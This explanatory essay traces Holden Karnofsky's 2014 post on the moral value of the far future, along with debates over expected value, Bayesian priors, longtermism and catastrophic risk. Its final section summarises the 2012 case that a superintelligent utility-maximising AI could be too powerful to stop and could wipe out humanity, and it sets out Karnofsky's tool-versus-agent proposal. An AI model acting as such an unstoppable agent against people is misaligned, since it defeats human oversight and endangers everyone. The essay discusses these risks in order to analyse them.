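# Karnofsky's "The Moral Value of the Far Future" and Open Philanthropy's turn to longtermism

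## Background: the astronomical waste argument and Karnofsky's distrust of rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky's July 2014 blog post "The Moral Value of the Far Future" discusses how much the interests of people not yet born should influence a large philanthropic funder. Karnofsky had founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. GiveWell researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, mostly ones that prevent disease in poor countries. Its first business plan proposed to measure charities in units such as the number of people lifted into decently paid work per dollar per year. Karnofsky recalled in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (November 2011) that the available figures turned out to be extraordinarily rough. The staff instead required a charity to look cost-effective enough to pass a threshold, and then judged it mostly on how well its claims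 held up under scrutiny.

That method suits bed nets better than it suits scientific research or political advocacy. In 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs to look at giving opportunities of any kind. From 2012 it worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so its conclusions could influence how a very large fortune was spent. By June 2014, according to GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, the causes under consideration included factory farming, global catastrophes, US intellectual property law and global health. There is no common unit for measuring results across all of these causes. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that August.

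### Bostrom's argument

If future people count, one argument seems to settle the comparison between such causes. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed that the supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars and that a computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people. Each century of delay in colonising it therefore forfeits about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans only. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forfeit more than 10¹³ lives.

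Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should focus on reducing existential risk rather than hurrying technology along. By existential risk he meant the risk of an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing anyone does now could shift the date of colonisation by more than years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses one per cent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that colonisation never begins. Bostrom similarly held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

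The last step uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Since the value of colonisation is so large, even a slight change in its probability outweighs everything else in the sum. Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's instruction to maximise expected utility to a simpler one, "Minimize existential risk!" (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* points out that writers now mostly use the phrase for the cost of failing to expand, and seldom for the cost of delay, which was its original sense.)

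The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that later lives count about as much as present ones. Bostrom thought the last two assumptions need not hold exactly. He also considered a person-affecting view, on which we owe nothing to people who might never exist. On that view, the harm of extinction is that people alive today would each lose about 40 years of life, a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty. Existential risk would then outweigh other concerns only if some people alive today might live to enjoy the colonised future, and Bostrom thought it rash to put the chance of that below one per cent.

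The argument hardly depends on the exact figures. Even on the smaller count, and for a single generation, a donation that raised the odds of colonisation by one part in 10¹⁵ would be worth 10⁸ lives, more than the same donation could save through any vaccination programme.

### The 2011 adjustment

Karnofsky had met many people who reasoned this way. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he described their view that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best to support on "any imaginable probability of success". He compared it with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands ten dollars and threatens, if refused, to harm N people by magic. However unlikely the threat, some N is large enough to give paying the higher expected value. Almost everyone thinks that paying would be foolish, but it is hard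 to say why. The puzzle was named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, the AI-risk organisation that Karnofsky criticised at length in 2012.

Karnofsky objected to multiplying several guesses together and treating the product as the expected value because the guesses seem as likely to be too low as too high. A donor who reasoned this way would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, given a wild guess that the same $1,000 could save two lives through medical research. He wanted a method that favours well-grounded estimates over shaky ones.

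The website BeerAdvocate supplied a simple model by ranking beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88. The site's average acts as a prior, the score one would expect before seeing any of a beer's reviews, and it takes many reviews to move the beer's score far from it.

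Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error. A cost-effectiveness estimate is treated like a reading from a noisy instrument. Let the prior have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and let the estimate be m₁ with an error of standard deviation s₁. If both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, Bayes's rule weights each by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

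Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, standing for an average use of the money, and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X on this scale, but the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error is also X. The formula gives (X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²), which simplifies to X/(X² + 1). The result is highest, at 0.5, for a claim of 1. Beyond that, it falls as the mugger promises more, to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000.

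The usual way to be cautious is to assume a 99.99% chance that a claim is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is right. A claim of one million then still counts as 100. Under Karnofsky's formula, it counts as 0.000001.

Further checking raises the maximum adjusted value. With K independent estimates that all give X, each as rough as the first, the adjusted value becomes KX/(X² + K). This is highest when X equals the square root of K, where it is half the square root of K, so four estimates allow a value of at most 1 and a hundred allow at most 5. In GiveWell's November post, Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor should work on improving it before comparing magnitudes. But he doubted that anyone could carry out the adjustment formally, because nobody knows the right prior for charities. He trusted his intuitions more than the model, which he offered to illustrate them.

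Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, replied that the post conflated the question of whether to maximise expected value with the question of how to calculate it. Amodei answered in the comments under GiveWell's August post that expected value may be the right goal but a bad tool in practice, much as particle physics is a bad way to explain the Second World War. Karnofsky agreed with Amodei.

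### How much the formula supports

The downturn, in which the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, depends on letting the error grow in step with the claim. If the error is fixed at 10, the adjusted value is X/101, which always rises with X. Karnofsky linked the two because, in his view, a back-of-the-envelope figure of 1,000 is no less likely to be worthless than a figure of 10. A normal error of size X keeps that chance constant, at about 16%. Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With X/2, the adjusted value still falls, but only once X passes 2. With the square root, it is X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. Nobody had measured how fast such errors grow.

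The result also depends on the scale. Charities seem to differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so it is natural to measure them in powers of ten. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that scale, and the estimate has a standard error of three powers of ten, the estimate gets one tenth of the weight. A claim that a charity is 10¹⁰ times as good as the typical one then shrinks to a median of 10, and a claim of 10²⁰ shrinks to a median of 100. The discount is enormous, but the larger claim still has the higher median, and a claim of 10³⁸ would keep a median above 6,000. Larger claims end up with lower medians only if the error in powers of ten also grows with the claim. For example, a claim of 10¹⁰ with a standard error of ten powers of ten falls to a median of about 1.3.

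These medians also understate the expected value, because a few very high possibilities raise the average. In the example with an error of three, the average is about eleven times the median. The March 2013 LessWrong post *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* raised this point against Karnofsky's claim that his conclusions carry over to such scales.

Its main objection was to the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that it gives almost no probability to values far from the middle. On Karnofsky's prior, a charity ten standard deviations above average is about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so hardly any evidence could establish that one exists. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had made the same objection in 2011 using historical cases. He argued that someone with a normal prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that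 smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution did vastly more good than ordinary charity.

Shulman then derived what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a fair chance of a long and populous future, then some projects, such as the search for dangerous asteroids, must be immensely cost-effective. Under the prior, no project is that cost-effective, so a person could apparently conclude just by thinking about charities that humanity has no such future.

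The 2013 post gave figures for the asteroid case. An impact large enough to cause extinction happens perhaps once in a hundred million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. A programme costing roughly $100 million had ruled out an imminent one. That works out at one present life and one part in 10¹⁰ of humanity's future for every $10,000. Foreign aid at $1,000 per life would save ten lives for the same money, so it would be no better if that fraction of the future counted for as much as ten lives.

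Karnofsky conceded early on that a literal normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable. He held that most other priors lead to the same conclusion, and that a prior does so when the probability it gives to an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If that probability falls a hundredfold each time X grows tenfold, larger claimed impacts contribute less and less to the expected value. If it falls only threefold, they contribute more and more, and the problem of Pascal's Mugging returns. Karnofsky said he had not proved the general claim.

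Karnofsky (2014) returned to the matter three years later in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, where he considered a donation said to save 10⁵⁰ lives. A donor who has no idea of the probability might feel that anything below one in a million would be overconfident, and so arrive at an expected 10⁴⁴ lives. The donor has then gone from confusion to near-certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky argued that if the donor's uncertainty really covers the whole range from almost nothing to 10⁴⁹ lives, the estimate carries almost no information, and combining it with even a modestly informative prior barely changes the prior. This argument does not depend on the prior having thin tails.

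Karnofsky also clarified that his prior described how good an action would look to a better-informed judge, and put no limit on how good the future could be. An amateur who makes a hundred investments may see several do very well, even though each was a poor bet when he made it. This distinction greatly weakens the Doomsday Argument, since a vast future does not make any particular donor good at finding a way to secure it. It is a weaker answer to the asteroid case, where both the risk and the cost were fairly well known, but Karnofsky did not need to resist that case. He wrote that he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, and that he had long thought reducing global catastrophic risks was a promising cause.

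Yudkowsky partly agreed with Karnofsky here. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he said he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts. He argued for work on AI on the grounds that the probability of a large impact was high. They still disagreed about how well anyone could support such a claim.

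### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky expressed the same distrust without formulas in his June 2014 post. In what he called sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows from the guesses. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several separate perspectives, works out what each implies, and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain. How much influence a perspective gets depends on its robustness, by which he meant roughly the odds that its conclusion would stay the same given more information, perspectives and intelligence.

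As an example, Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A careful sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then lowers both figures.

| Reason for the reduction | Vaccination | Space colonisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable figures | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation | 50% | 75% |
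| Expert opinion favours vaccination | none | 80% |
| Better track record of charities like the vaccination one | none | 95% |
| Share of the estimate that survives | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

The reductions favour vaccination by a factor of only 2,000, so space colonisation still comes out ahead if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times higher. Karnofsky mentions a goal "200 billion times as important" as its rival, and dividing that lead by 2,000 still leaves a factor of 100 million. An estimate as large as Bostrom's would outweigh any discount a cautious person would think to apply.

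The cluster thinker starts from the same facts and gives some weight to the calculation, which favours space colonisation. But expert opinion, the track record and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker can be fairly confident in these signals. The cluster thinker therefore chooses vaccination, and would still choose it if someone added ten zeros to the value of space colonisation, because they limit how much weight a shaky argument can have, however large the number it produces.

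Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect better decisions this way. A long chain of reasoning fails if one step is badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had justified signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80% likely. If the true probability of just one is 1 in 100,000, the calculation is useless. People who build forecasting systems combine several models, and they suspect a coding error when one model's output differs from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰. A drunk person who finds a brilliant argument for jumping from a height should distrust it however large the promised benefit, because he would be using the same impaired judgement to correct any mistakes in it.

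Robert Wiblin, a writer in the effective altruism movement, pointed out a drawback of the cap in the comments. In his example, people who believe that the solar system is all there is decide against space colonisation, which gets the maximum score for potential but loses on the other criteria. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The score for potential is already at its maximum, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails in the cases where most is at stake. Karnofsky answered that an ideal reasoner might well not change the decision after such a discovery. Neither had a way to test this, and it is hard to think of one.

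Shulman objected to the example for a different reason. He wrote that gaps of many orders of magnitude tend to appear when people count the effects on future generations for one cause and ignore them for the other. Vaccination also has long-run effects, and including them would narrow the gap before any cap was applied.

Karnofsky believed the world needed more sequence thinking, which produces new ideas and exposes its assumptions to criticism, and he wanted to use cluster thinking only for the final choice. GiveWell could therefore back several causes at once, each promising on some view of animals or of the far future, without deciding which view was right. Karnofsky also listed cases in which he had dismissed a chain of reasoning too quickly because he had underestimated the work behind it. One was what effective altruists concerned with the long-term future said about the most worrying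 global catastrophic risks.

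## What the 2014 post argued

Karnofsky's *The moral value of the far future* appeared on the GiveWell Blog on 3 July 2014, and Open Philanthropy later republished it on its website. He wrote that he spoke for himself because the staff did not fully agree on these questions, though he thought most of them would accept most of the post.

The post followed a long argument with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In January 2014 Karnofsky discussed existential risk with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, and they continued by email. They edited the emails into a single dialogue (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), in which Karnofsky admitted he had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the far future. People kept asking him how likely humanity was to colonise the stars and how much that would be worth. He had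 no idea, and he was unhappy endorsing either a small figure or a large one. He told Yudkowsky that he would write a post explaining his view.

### The value of future generations

Karnofsky accepted that most of the good we do may go to people not yet born. Living conditions have improved enormously over several hundred years, and the people who contributed have probably helped later generations far more than their own. He expected conditions to keep improving, and saw some chance of much larger gains from new technology, space colonisation or a spread of empathy and altruism.

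Karnofsky called the indirect and later consequences of doing good "flow-through effects". In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (May 2013), he gave the example of bed nets. They protect people from malaria and leave them better able to contribute to society, which may help others do the same. He thought such effects could conceivably be much larger than the direct benefit.

This view made him more interested in scientific research and global catastrophic risks. Without it, he would probably have favoured aid to poor people in developing countries, and he would have been far more interested in animal welfare. The view made animal welfare less of a priority because a hen that suffers less does not go on to help anyone else. Jacy Anthis objected in the comments that the far future may contain vast numbers of animals and other non-human minds, and that campaigns against factory farming could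 change how people treat them. Anthis also thought such campaigns were unlikely to do long-term harm, whereas economic growth might. Karnofsky replied that empowering humans can lead to other benefits in more ways than changing attitudes to animals can, though neither of them had measured either effect.

Karnofsky gave Bostrom's argument only limited weight. He saw no obvious flaw in it, but he thought its predictions about the distant future rested on little but speculation. Under cluster thinking, that meant the argument was not robust enough to dominate his decisions.

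Karnofsky was also highly uncertain whether causing a person to exist is worth even a tenth as much as saving a life, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the case for the far future could be made without assuming that it is. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, he proposed dividing history into long periods and adding up how well each one goes, so that the value of a good period would not depend on how many others there had been.

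Beckstead supported this with a story in which world leaders plan a defence against asteroids for the sake of future generations, then learn that a huge and flourishing civilisation elsewhere planted life on Earth. If additional good periods counted for less and less, this discovery would be a reason to care less about the defence, which seems absurd. He thought only two sorts of view could plausibly defeat his conclusion. One is a strict form of the person-affecting view that Bostrom had considered, and the other puts a cap, or something close to one, on the total value of the future.

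In *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2014), Beckstead put a simpler case to Karnofsky. If bad management of climate change left the future 1% worse for ever, the loss in a large enough civilisation would outweigh any short-term concern, even if creating new people counted for little. Karnofsky thought this was probably right but pointed out that caring about 1% improvements favours making people better off in general. Beckstead agreed that it shifts some emphasis away from averting disasters. His weaker premises therefore make a better case for the importance of the far future than for putting extinction prevention first.

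Karnofsky doubted that astronomical numbers added much anyway. He suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the number of people now alive, and thought this would lead to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead proposed testing this on refuges, shelters where some people could survive a global disaster. He first said refuges would be "obviously dumb" on Karnofsky's figure, but changed his mind after doing the calculation. With a population of ten billion, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a refuge costing $1 billion removes a thousandth of that risk, the refuge saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. Beckstead doubted that refuges would work that well, but the calculation supported Karnofsky's point.

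### Why catastrophic risks need not come first

Karnofsky's second claim was that even someone who fully accepts Bostrom's argument need not put catastrophic risks first. This depends partly on the definition of "existential risk". In the January conversation, Karnofsky took the term to mean events that would kill everyone more or less immediately, and it took some time to discover that the others were using Bostrom's broader definition. Because that definition includes long-term economic stagnation, almost any contribution to human progress could count as reducing existential risk.

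Yudkowsky reread "Astronomical Waste" and found nothing incorrect in it, but he wished Bostrom had warned that charities working explicitly on existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it. He also endorsed Karnofsky's complaint that people were citing the essay to show where money should go, even though Bostrom had not discussed how much attention these risks already received.

Karnofsky argued that a very uncertain donor who sees no good opportunity to make an enormous difference should make a small difference that is very likely to be positive, even if the donor can't trace how it will affect the far future. Yudkowsky had objected by email that the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, is very unlikely to be the one that does the most for the next billion years.

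Karnofsky replied that he was making a different claim, that someone who has studied one way of doing good and not another should give to the one they understand. A dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week helping it should probably spend the week working as a dentist. Karnofsky expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like the Against Malaria Foundation, but he did not know which organisation it was, and he thought giving to bed nets was better than guessing at random. Yudkowsky found this far more reasonable. Karnofsky's claim also implies that the argument for bed nets gets weaker as the donor learns more about the alternatives.

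In the post, Karnofsky gave four reasons to think that doing tangible good is a sensible way to help the future.

Karnofsky argued that people who took solid opportunities to do good have done far more for later generations than people who acted on uncertain arguments about the far future. He cited the steam engine and the many small contributions to economic growth, and knew of few successes of the second kind. But most human effort has always gone into near-term aims, so most successes would come from such efforts even if long-range planning worked better per attempt. Karnofsky had no figures for the number of attempts. In January, Yudkowsky had raised an example of foresight for a different purpose. The physicist Leó Szilárd saw the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction early and arranged Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. The letter led to the Manhattan Project, so it is hard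 to say whether the example supports or weakens Karnofsky's argument.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that Karnofsky had overlooked an obviously robust way to help the future, which is to save money for later people to spend, and Pablo Stafforini agreed. Karnofsky replied that he would find it very hard to write conditions for spending money in a hundred years that he could trust to reflect his values. He also doubted the benefit of compound interest. At 2% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1 million in 350 years, but much of that growth may only compensate lenders for waiting, so the investment may not have created $1 million of value. He added that saving a child's life is also an investment whose benefits grow.

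Karnofsky thought that civilisation as a whole had shaped the far future better than any individual mind had. People pursuing fairly short-term goals have often done good they could not have foreseen. He concluded that donors should look for unusually good opportunities that others have missed, much as an investor tries to beat the market. In the emails he said that he had repeatedly had an idea nobody seemed to be working on, and later found that capable people were already working on a better version.

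This comparison is weakest for the causes under dispute. People in the distant future cannot buy anything or vote, so nobody today gains much by serving them. Karnofsky told Beckstead that most existential risks get little attention because the people who would benefit from reducing them are so widely spread. He also held that a market can look perfectly efficient to someone ignorant and full of opportunities to a leading expert, so his advice again depends on how much the donor knows.

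**Learning from feedback.** Karnofsky argued that people learn more from work with visible results than from work based on a best guess about the far future. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had suggested that the greatest benefit of donations to GiveWell's top charities might have been making GiveWell more skilled and influential. Karnofsky thought this was the kind of benefit to expect from doing something well. He had used similar reasoning in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a recorded call with Beckstead, Shulman, Wiblin and the researcher Paul Christiano. One of them suggested that GiveWell should study how lower infant mortality changes a country over 50 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that the question was important but expected to end up with guesses he wouldn't trust. He preferred questions that a few interviews could answer, such as how many other funders were working on a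 problem.

Feedback of this kind shows whether bed nets prevent malaria. It does not show whether preventing malaria improves the far future, which is the part of the argument that most needs support. (Karnofsky later came to put less weight on feedback.)

**Human empowerment.** Karnofsky's last reason was that richer, healthier and better-educated people are more able to prevent catastrophes. In 2013 he had tried to show how such indirect effects could change a donor's priorities. In his example, a donor has a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. The direct benefits are 100 expected lives for X and 1,000 for Y. But each person saved also has a 1% chance of trying to solve the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor. Solving X would therefore lead about ten people to work on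 Y, with a combined chance of about 1% of solving it.

Karnofsky concluded that working on X is about ten times better, but he left out the 90% chance that the donor fails to solve X. With that included, X is worth about 1,100 expected lives and Y about 1,001, so they are nearly equal, which is still a large change from the direct comparison. Beckstead objected that the example works only because there is nothing left to do once someone solves Y. In a world full of problems, he argued, saving a thousand times as many people should produce about a thousand times as many helpers. He later decided that the example could apply to problems where success is all or nothing and changes the world, and Karnofsky accepted that limit. Ord added that even if the indirect effects of growth are good, they may be tiny compared with the direct effects of a health programme.

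It is also unclear whether faster progress makes the world safer. In GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* (July 2013), Karnofsky argued that it usually does, because it shortens the time between when a danger appears and when people develop protection against it. If each year of that gap carries a fixed risk, doubling the speed of all development roughly halves the total risk. But if the risk comes with each new invention, speed makes no difference, and if the protection takes a fixed number of years to develop, however rich the world is, faster progress makes the gap longer.

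Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser feared the last of these for AI. They thought that many researchers could work on more powerful AI at once, while research on making it safe had to proceed step by step, so growth might speed up the work on power more than the work on safety. They were much less sure of this than of their other views about AI. Karnofsky had accepted in 2013 that slower development could be safer if people had identified a risk in advance and had a promising plan for it, but he knew of no compelling example. At the January meeting, he compared progress to a giant wave that is very good overall, and said that MIRI was worried about one fish in it (full transcript in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014, *01-16-2014 conversation*). He also thought that advanced AI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be good.

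Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, commented on the post that the speed of progress matters only if it affects how good the future is. Faster technological progress clearly helps people over the next few decades, but it may just make the same distant future arrive sooner. Karnofsky agreed with the principle, though he did not think Bostrom had conclusively established it. His own argument meets Tomasik's condition, since a shorter period of danger would make a good future more likely. But he said little about how a particular donation would do this. When Yudkowsky asked how bed nets could make the long-term future 1% better, Karnofsky suggested that a slightly better world might handle a great upheaval slightly better, and added that he had not thought about it much.

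Dickens (2015), in *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?*, used Karnofsky's standard to challenge the case for bed nets. The evidence that they prevent malaria is strong, but their effects on population and economic growth could matter much more than the lives saved, and nobody knows whether those effects are good. A donor who judges everything by the far future therefore cannot call bed nets a safe choice. Karnofsky would have to appeal to the general record of human progress, which provides little evidence about any one charity.

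### Catastrophic risks as one promising cause

Third, Karnofsky claimed that reducing global catastrophic risks is a promising area for philanthropy. It suits donors who can wait a long time for benefits spread over many people, and few other philanthropists were working on it. He also gave some weight to the argument that a catastrophe could damage the far future so badly that even a small reduction in risk would be very valuable. In January, Yudkowsky had asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky answered that he would need less than Good Ventures had.

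Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks because he thought people could not reliably tell which disasters humanity would never recover from. Rapid progress has occupied a very short part of history, and nobody fully understands what started it, so a disaster that interrupted it might end it permanently. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the estimates involved too much guesswork to support such sharp distinctions.

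He also thought that not enough was known at the time to justify calling catastrophic risk the most important cause. Scientific research might do more for the far future, especially if the risks proved minor or if science was essential to reducing them. Aid to poor people might be better if his views about the future were wrong, or if people could do little about the risks. Policy work could help both present and future people, and exploring several areas might uncover opportunities that nobody had imagined.

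Karnofsky also limited his argument for tangible good. It was only one of the reasons behind GiveWell's recommendations, and GiveWell also allowed for the possibility that the best way to do good is simply to help people now. He did not want to discourage people who understood an ambitious project well from backing it, even if it was unlikely to succeed. He thought GiveWell had become much better placed to support such projects, and wrote that it would become more willing "to go out on a limb" as it learned more.

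### Strong longtermism and unpredictability

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defended a view much closer to Bostrom's in *The case for strong longtermism*. They defined the far future as everything more than about a hundred years away. They held that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near the best overall is also near the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

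They compared several ways of reducing risk with bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. The table gives the lives saved per $100 under their three estimates of the number of future people. The last column applies the same reductions in risk to 50 billion people, the number used here for Karnofsky's figure of five times the present population.

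| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10¹⁴ lives | 5 × 10¹⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Better health care against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 0.05 |

On these numbers, Karnofsky was wrong to think that we would make much the same choices whether the far future's value is large or overwhelming. Work on asteroids and pandemics is far more cost-effective than bed nets on the two higher estimates and far less cost-effective on his, although the pandemic figure leaves out everyone saved from smaller outbreaks. AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets on all three estimates, but only by a factor of two on Karnofsky's. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged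 that there was no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so this result depends on the kind of estimate that Karnofsky distrusted.

The table also does not refute Karnofsky's second claim, because it omits the long-run effects of bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill allowed that bed nets might be the best way to improve the far future, though like Yudkowsky they thought such a coincidence unlikely. They agreed with Karnofsky that it matters how neglected a cause is, and were unsure whether their view would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

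They took seriously the objection that the far future is too unpredictable to dominate decisions. Under what they called the washing-out hypothesis, an action's expected effect shrinks over time, perhaps fast enough that near-term effects matter most. For example, if the expected effect shrinks by 1% a year, the total over all time is only about 100 times the first year's effect, and more than half of it comes in the first century. Whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion then makes almost no difference to the total.

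Greaves and MacAskill accepted that this is true of many decisions, but they answered that some conditions, once reached, last for an extremely long time. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals might be another. An action that changes the chance of entering such a condition has effects that hardly fade. The AI case also avoids the dispute about creating people, because there may be a large population either way and the difference is in how well its members live. This answer works only if people can tell which actions change those chances, and in which direction.

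The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that even trivial choices affect which people are later born, and so have enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill replied that for everyday choices these unknown effects plausibly cancel out, since they are as likely to be good as bad. They thought it too pessimistic to hold that deliberate work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

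Greaves and MacAskill also considered people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They would probably not have thought of speeding up science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. This is close to Karnofsky's point about the track record. Greaves and MacAskill answered that a decision can be reasonable given what a person knows, and that when people set their probabilities, they can allow for possibilities they have not thought of. This is a reason to think the medieval planner was rational, but it gives a donor little reason to expect better results.

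Greaves and MacAskill's case ultimately depends on which probabilities are reasonable. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and spending $1 billion on AI safety removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves an expected 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets. They considered that combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledged that the question is contentious.

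## How Karnofsky came to prioritise AI risk, 2012 to 2017

### The 2012 critique

Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

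The institute thought someone might, within 20 to 100 years, build a computer vastly more intelligent than people. It expected such a machine to maximise some measure of value, called a utility function, and to be too powerful for anyone to stop. People value only a small part of what is possible, so a function written without great care would probably lead the machine to wipe them out. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to write a "Friendly" function, one that roughly matches what people want.

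Karnofsky replied that a machine built on this plan would be extraordinarily dangerous however careful its builders were. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument for the machine's safety, he put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%. The argument might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might leave something out, as still happens in cryptography after decades of work. The institute held that a small error would be fatal, and nobody could test the theory before relying on it.

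Karnofsky thought a different design, which he called a tool, would be safer. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Almost all software can run as a tool, so he expected very advanced AI to do so too, and a powerful tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent. Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers in such a hurry would also ignore the institute's theory.

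Karnofsky also thought the theory was premature, because narrower kinds of AI might transform the world before a general one existed. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He therefore thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect. If it had one, he expected it to increase the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

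His doubts about the organisation were just as serious. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, it avoided tests of its abilities, and its staff seemed to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success made the institute worth funding. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too.

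He nevertheless called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause". He suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for future organisations. None of his objections to the institute depended on how much future people matter.

### The search for counterarguments

Karnofsky later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that expert opinion had mattered most to him at the time. He had expected any important subject to have experts, and few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, so he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

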